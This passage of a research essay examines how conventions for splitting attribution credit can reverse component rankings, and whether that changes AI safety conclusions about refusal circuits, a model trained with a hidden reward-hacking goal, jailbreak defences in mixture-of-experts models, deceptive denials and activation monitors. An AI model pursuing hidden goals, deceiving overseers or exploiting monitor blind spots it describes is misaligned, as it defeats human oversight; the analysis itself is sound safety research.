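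The same argument works for neural networks if we replace the counts with the average change in output when a component joins a group of a given size. It also explains how noising and denoising could rank GPT-2's heads so differently, since noising uses the largest groups and denoising uses the smallest.

Rules can disagree extremely when there are many components. In *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, Saari and Sieberg show that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings always agree for three players but can be opposite for more. They also prove that, for some 15-player game, different indices produce over a trillion of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible rankings.

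### A check to run

An analyst can start with a test that takes 2n + 2 runs of the model, or 290 for the heads of GPT-2 small:

1. Fix the output measure, the components and their baselines.
2. Run the model with every component at its baseline, with every component at its actual value, with each component switched on alone, and with each switched off alone.
3. For each pair that matters, subtract the loss from removing B from A's main effect. Then subtract B's main effect from the loss from removing A.
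4. If the two results have opposite signs, report that the ranking depends on the convention.
5. If they have the same sign, calculate the full bound before calling the ranking safe, unless there is good reason to think that all the synergies have the same sign.

Each result in step 3 is a lead that some rule in the Harsanyi set produces, so opposite signs prove that a reversal is possible, whatever the signs of the synergies. When the synergies are positive, the smaller lead comes from giving B every synergy it takes part in and A only its main effect. For the refusal circuit, the results are 4 − 16 = −12 and 20 − 0 = 20, so the ranking can reverse. For the gate that moved from 0.1 to 0.9, they are 3.2 − 0.9 = 2.3 and 4.0 − 0.1 = 3.9. Both are positive and there is only one synergy, so no rule in the set can reverse the gate's lead.

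A change of convention can reverse the ranking of two components even if they show no synergy when tested with everything else running normally. In g × v + z, with v held at 3, g adds 6, z adds 4 and the two have no synergy, so the test ranks g above z. A rule that gives all the product's credit to v ranks z above g, because g gets no credit.

Step 5 matters because mixed signs can be common. Delbianco and Tohmé also studied a 15-input model that forecasts the size of retail orders, and ran all 32,768 combinations of inputs in under a minute. A quarter of the synergies were negative. The absolute values of the pairwise synergies added up to 3.55 times the total to be divided, and those of the three-way synergies to 3.70 times. With synergies this large, the worst-case bound would probably guarantee few rankings. Unit price ranked fifth under the Shapley value but third under the *nucleolus*,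 which minimizes the largest shortfall of any group.

For larger models, the analyst has to estimate the synergies, perhaps with a sparse search such as SPEX. An estimate with good overall accuracy may still give some features the wrong share. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted an approximation with only main effects and pairs, which explained about 90% of the variation in the value of held-out groups but got at least one feature's nucleolus share wrong by about 0.18 of the total. Including three-way synergies reduced the largest error to 0.02.

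They also forced the estimated synergies to be non-negative so that the faster method would apply, and the resulting fit set every synergy to zero. The attribution passed the stability test for the approximation, but in the actual model it gave one group of features too little credit, by about 72% of the total.

### What the check takes as given

The check covers only how synergies are divided. The synergies themselves depend on the choices made in step 1, and different choices can produce opposite rankings that both pass the check.

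Changing the baseline alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 5. With baselines of 0.1 for the gate and 4 for the signal, the gate gets more credit than the signal under every division of the interaction. If the gate's baseline is raised to 0.9, the signal gets all the credit under every division.

Redefining the components can turn a main effect into synergy. In the refusal circuit, A's main effect of 4 is its contribution to the gate multiplied by its contribution to the signal. If the analyst lists those contributions as two components, neither produces anything alone, and the 4 units become another synergy to divide.

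The output measure matters just as much. In the running example with baselines of 1, the synergy of 2 is larger than the gap of 1 between the main effects, so dividing the synergy differently can reverse the ranking. If the analyst measures the logarithm of the output instead, the product becomes a sum with main effects of 0.69 and 1.10 and no synergy, so v leads under every division. The choice of measure can also introduce synergies. The phone model adds up its features' contributions to the logarithm of the price, but the variance of its predictions contains synergies because the features are correlated.

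*Beyond Shapley Values* argues that choosing how to value each set of components is the most important decision in attribution, and that no way of dividing credit can correct a poor choice. One of its examples is a model that adds two independent inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. Suppose we value each set of inputs by how much of the output's variance it can predict. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley value gives the first two inputs 0.34 and 0.50 of the credit, and the ignored input 0.16. If we instead replaced absent inputs with fixed baselines, the ignored input would get no credit.

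*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) provides some evidence on how often the output measure changes a decision. It examined methods that credit training examples for a model's performance, including the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, and varied only the performance measure while keeping the rule for dividing credit fixed. The typical example's rank could shift considerably, and for 2% to 5% of examples, the choice of measure determined whether a filter that drops the lowest-ranked tenth would remove them.

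## Do safety conclusions change with the convention?

No published study appears to answer this directly. A direct test would use one model and one safety-relevant behaviour, keep the baseline, the output measure and every other rule fixed, and check whether changing only how products divide their credit changes which component ranks first. Cascone and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind in gated MLPs, but they were studying video captions, not refusal or deception. The toy refusal circuit shows that a reversal is possible, because either the detector or the writer ranks first depending on the rule, but nobody has demonstrated a reversal in a real safety case or ruled one out.

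The rest of the evidence is indirect. Most of it compares whole methods that differ in several ways at once.

### Two lists of weights for the same refusal

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They made four open chat models refuse harmful requests more often by silencing a few rows of their weight matrices. A row is the set of weights that produces one of a matrix's outputs. They ranked the rows by their contribution to the model's preference between refusing and complying, comparing harmful requests with matched harmless ones. One ranking used AttnLRP, which splits credit for a product evenly between its factors, and another used integrated gradients.

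The two methods mostly chose different rows. For every model and each of five kinds of harm, the overlap between the top 1% of rows in each ranking (rows on both lists divided by rows on at least one) was 3–6%, compared with 0.5% for random lists. Each list therefore shared about 6–11% of its rows with the other.

Yet both edits raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime from less than 50% to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. The choice of rows also mattered. When Eswar and colleagues instead silenced random rows, with the same number in each layer as AttnLRP had chosen, the refusal rate was 46 to 77 percentage points lower.

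They conclude that refusal is redundant, so many different sets of rows are enough to produce it. They didn't test whether any set is necessary, and they warn that calling the top rows *the* mechanism requires this stronger evidence of necessity. An engineer could use either list to edit the model, but neither supports the claim that refusal depends on those rows.

In Llama 3.1 8B, AttnLRP favoured late layers while integrated gradients favoured early ones. The splitting rule may explain little of this disagreement, because integrated gradients with zero baselines also splits a simple product evenly. The two methods also treat softmax and normalisation differently.

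Changing only the splitting rule would alter AttnLRP's list. About 78% of its top rows in Llama 3.1 8B belong to the two matrices that compute the gates and signals of MLPs. Under the even split, the gate row and the signal row for the same coordinate get equal credit, whereas under the all-to-signal rule the gate row gets none. But zeroing either row makes the product of gate and signal zero, so the effect on that coordinate is the same. The all-to-signal rule could therefore remove every gate row from the list and still lead to an edit that disables many of the same coordinates.

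Integrated gradients achieved more refusal in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, and the methods were level on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Each method used its own best settings, including the number of rows to silence, so these results don't compare the rankings alone. After the edits, Llama 3.1 8B also refused more of the harder harmless requests that only look harmful, with its refusal rate rising from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. An engineer would probably choose between the edits by such side effects, which attributions don't measure.

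Arora and colleagues also found that Matryoshka attribution and Expected Gradients, a sampled version of integrated gradients, select refusal-related weights with different side effects on general abilities. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the splitting rule either, because Matryoshka attribution doesn't have one. On ordinary benchmark tasks, Matryoshka attribution's ranking differed from those of the weaker gradient methods much more for MLP blocks than for attention heads. If the same holds for refusal, the choice of method matters most for MLP blocks, which contained most of AttnLRP's top rows.

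### Refusal and hidden goals under frozen attention

The best-known safety case studies built on attribution graphs are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a harmful request, and the graph traces the refusal to general "harmful request" features, which receive input from features for particular dangers. In another, researchers trained a version of the model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the reward models that score its answers. Features representing those flaws were active whenever the model played the assistant. In both cases, the researchers also intervened on features directly and checked that the output changed in response.

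Attention was frozen in these graphs, so anything that made a head attend to a dangerous word or to the start of the assistant's turn received no credit. Crediting queries and keys could reveal more features further upstream, but it is unknown whether it would, because none of the query–key case studies by Kamath and colleagues revisits refusal or hidden goals.

In their multiple-choice example, the old edge stayed correct, but the explanation no longer began there. If refusal works similarly, a revised explanation might keep the "harmful request" features but no longer start from them. The results of directly changing features would also remain valid. They show that a feature matters, but they can't show that a feature with no edge in the graph is unimportant.

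There is some evidence that the attention heads identified as most important for safety differ depending on whether one examines their attention patterns or their values. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in Llama-2-7b-chat, the ten heads that matter most for safety through their attention patterns have minimal overlap with the ten that matter most through their values.

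The two lists come from different experiments, so both can be right, and the difference between them isn't a disagreement between splitting rules. Part of the difference may also come from the baseline, since a head without values writes nothing, while a head with a different attention pattern writes something else. But most circuit methods score a head by what it writes, which is closer to the test of values, so they could miss heads that mainly select the right token. The refusal head that Frank found in Qwen3-8B, which ranks low by direct contribution, may be another example.

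### Router or experts?

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's weight multiplies the expert's output, so either could get the credit for safe behaviour. Of two groups that defend such models, one credits the router and the other credits the expert.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, emphasise the router's role in how further training (fine-tuning) erodes a model's safety. As fine-tuning went on, the router sent harmful requests to different experts than before, and this drift correlated strongly with the share of unsafe responses. The drift occurred even when the training data were harmless. Their defence penalises this drift. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, gave unsafe responses to 62% of harmful requests without the penalty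 and 5% with it.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, emphasise the experts. They wanted to make models resist adversarial prompts, and they suspected that ordinary safety training takes a shortcut, in which the router learns to avoid the experts that produce unsafe answers and those experts stay largely as they were. To test this, they recorded how the original OLMoE routed each prompt and forced the trained model to route it the same way. The figures below are the shares of harmless responses to three kinds of adversarial prompt:

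| Prompts | Original model | Trained model, original routing | Trained model, its own routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Restoring the original routing lowered the trained model's score by 0.38 to 0.46. Liang and colleagues also built a method that alternates between training selected experts under fixed routing and keeping the routing of adversarial prompts close to that of plain harmful requests. Models trained this way lost only 0.04 to 0.06 in the same test.

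The experiment shows that ordinary training made the model's safety depend on the new routing. It doesn't show that the routing deserves more credit than the other changes. There are four combinations of old and new routing with old and new weights, and the table covers three. The missing one is the original weights with the new routing. For FlipAttack, the even split would divide the total gain of 0.52 very differently depending on that result:

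| Harmless share with original weights and new routing | Credit for the other weights | Credit for the routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The weights get more credit if the new routing has no effect by itself (first row), but the routing gets more if the effects of the two changes add (last row). So even with a fixed splitting rule, the three measured combinations don't determine which change contributed more.

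Liang and colleagues ran two further tests of their own method that give results for all four combinations, assuming both used the same prompts, as the matching start and end points suggest. Putting the repaired experts' original weights back into the trained model lowered the harmless share from 1.00 to 0.31. Transplanting only the repaired experts into the original model raised it from 0.10 to 0.74.

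| | Other changes absent | Other changes present |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Repaired experts | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The repaired experts have a main effect of 0.64, the other changes (mainly to the router) have one of 0.21, and the synergy is 0.05. The gap of 0.43 between the main effects is much larger than the synergy, so the experts lead by at least 0.38 however the synergy is divided. This is one real safety conclusion that passes the reversal check, at least for these prompts and this choice of components.

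Changing the attribution method made little difference here either. Liang and colleagues first chose experts by how much more often successful attacks activated them, which counts only the router's decisions. When they ranked experts by integrated gradients instead, roughly three quarters of the 128 selected experts were the same. Training the experts from the second list gave a harmless share within 0.02 of the first list's.

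That agreement may not hold for refusal more generally. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that the experts identified by routing statistics did not reliably indicate where the refusal signal is.

The two defences conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. Kim and colleagues start from a safe model and ask what keeps it safe, while Liang and colleagues start from a model that fails and ask what would repair it. Noising and denoising can give different results for the same reason. Preserving the original routing can't help much if the original model already fails. When Liang and colleagues tried the routing penalty on adversarial prompts, it raised OLMoE's share of harmless responses under FlipAttack only from 0.47 to 0.53.

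The papers also use the term "safety-critical experts" for nearly opposite things. Kim and colleagues mean the experts that harmful requests have to reach for the model to respond safely, while Liang and colleagues mean the experts that successful attacks activate disproportionately. A reviewer who took the term from one paper and the monitoring advice from the other could monitor the wrong experts under any splitting rule.

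### When a threshold decides what counts

Attribution scores are often used only to produce a list of features. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes a safety method that identifies a "safety circuit" by applying a threshold to features' average attribution to refusal. The paper proves that the estimated circuit approaches the true one as the number of sample prompts grows. Halving the threshold requires about four times as many prompts for the same guarantee.

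The "true" circuit in this theorem is the one the chosen attribution rule would give with unlimited data. In the toy refusal circuit, with a threshold of 10, an analyst using the even split would include only the detector, and one using the all-to-signal rule would include only the writer. More prompts would make each analyst more certain of their own result.

Eswar and colleagues found a case where stability was misleading. On ordinary text, ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 samples as from 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994, well above AttnLRP's 0.913). But the ranking separated important rows from dispensable ones poorly, and the refusal edit based on average activation made the model refuse less.

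An analyst can at least report which parts of a circuit remain when the settings change. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes one attribution graph under many configurations and keeps only the edges that appear in every version. It records how often each of the other edges appears, so the analyst can leave out the unstable ones. This adds only 5.5% to the computation needed to produce the graph once.

But every version comes from the same attribution run and so uses the same splitting rule. If that run froze attention, an effect that passes only through keys will be missing from all of them, and the consensus will look just as strong. Accounting for the choice of rule would require a separate attribution run for each rule, which is computationally practical for most propagation methods.

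*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what unstable circuits would mean for regulation. It considers circuit-based statements that a developer might file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the technical documentation for high-risk systems. In GPT-2 small, circuits found under different defensible analyses varied less than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they carry information. But their functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement. The paper makes no claim about larger models, and GPT-2 small has no safety training to explain. The results are still a reason not to file a single circuit as if it were a measurement.

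### Is the behaviour really deception?

Every attribution needs an output to explain, and researchers studying deception can easily choose the wrong one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. The result looks deceptive, but nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on anyone.

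Shkolnikov describes four ways to misattribute deception:

- A model's report of a secret choice may not describe a choice that it had already made.
- A false answer may be an accident of random sampling, when the model's scores favoured the truth.
- A model may favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to any benefit from misleading someone.
- A model may mislead when it pays to, but have taken the strategy from its prompt or its training data.

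The sampling problem applies to attribution because most attribution methods explain the model's score for an answer. If the model happened to produce a denial that it scored below the truth, listing the components that contributed to the denial's score would not explain why the model produced it. In Anthropic's case study, the question of where the strategy came from mostly doesn't arise, because the researchers trained the hidden goal into the model.

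Shkolnikov compares two kinds of falsehood to test whether the benefit matters. A model that made an illegal trade protects its gains by denying it, but a model that made no trade gains nothing by confessing to one. Suppose component A adds 4 to the preference for the false answer in both situations, while component B adds 3 only when the falsehood benefits the model. When it does, the two effects add, so every splitting rule ranks A above B, by 4 to 3. But if we measure how much more the model favours the falsehood when it benefits from it, A contributes 0 and B contributes 3. The first ranking passes the reversal check, but it would mislead an analyst looking for the source of deception rather than of false answers in general.

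In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism others had proposed for it. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for deceiving. The framework therefore requires an experiment before anyone divides credit for deception, but it doesn't explain deception away.

### Editing, monitoring and approving

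In nearly all of these cases, the firmest conclusions came from interventions. This supports a reasonable argument against worrying about conventions at all, since nobody needs to know how to divide the credit if an engineer can try the edit or a reviewer can test the model.

For **editing**, the argument is mostly right. An edit's value depends on the joint effect of everything it changes and on its side effects on other inputs. Once Eswar and colleagues had two candidate edits, they could compare them without deciding which list was correct.

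The convention still affects which edits people try. OLMoE's 1,024 experts form 523,776 pairs, so nobody will test them all. A component that gets no credit will probably never become a candidate, so it makes sense to take candidates from more than one rule and then test them. Keeping only the components on which the rules agree may be a mistake. In Eswar and colleagues' tests on ordinary text, the rows that AttnLRP ranked highly but integrated gradients did not were a better guide to importance than the two methods' combined ranking.

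**Monitoring** is more sensitive to the split, because an engineer has to decide what to watch before the failure happens. The engineer needs to know which factor might change, and a factor's share of today's output doesn't show that. A monitor that tracks only the weights of the experts that produce safe answers won't detect when the router stops using them, which can happen after harmless fine-tuning. Tracking only the routing would miss changes to the experts themselves from training. Recording each router weight multiplied by its expert's output covers both changes at that layer.

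An engineer can also test whether a monitor detects deliberately produced failures, but the monitor may miss new failures that arise through a different mechanism.

Some monitors don't divide credit. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activations directly. The company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools don't need to measure how much each component contributed to the output.

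Attribution is more relevant to another task that Lindsey describes, finding the causes of misbehaviour after the fact. Investigators often ask which factors in the context drove a model's decision. If two factors mattered only in combination, say an ambiguous instruction and a misconfigured test environment, any percentage assigned to each depends on a convention. Rerunning the model without each factor in turn, and then without both, would give investigators results that don't depend on a convention.

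Whether to approve a model depends on what the whole model does, and how credit is divided doesn't change the rate of harmful responses in a test. The convention can affect the decision when a reviewer extrapolates from those tests, as in the earlier example where a reviewer approved an update because the component credited with refusal had not changed.

Testing behaviour alone isn't always enough either. In the main tests, the conventionally trained OLMoE and the version with repaired experts both gave harmless responses to at least 99% of the adversarial prompts, so a reviewer who knew only those scores would have rated them equally safe. But the conventionally trained model's safety depended on its routing, and when Liang and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this, it succeeded 60% of the time against that model and 12% against the repaired one. They had discovered the dependence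 by changing the routing, without dividing any credit.
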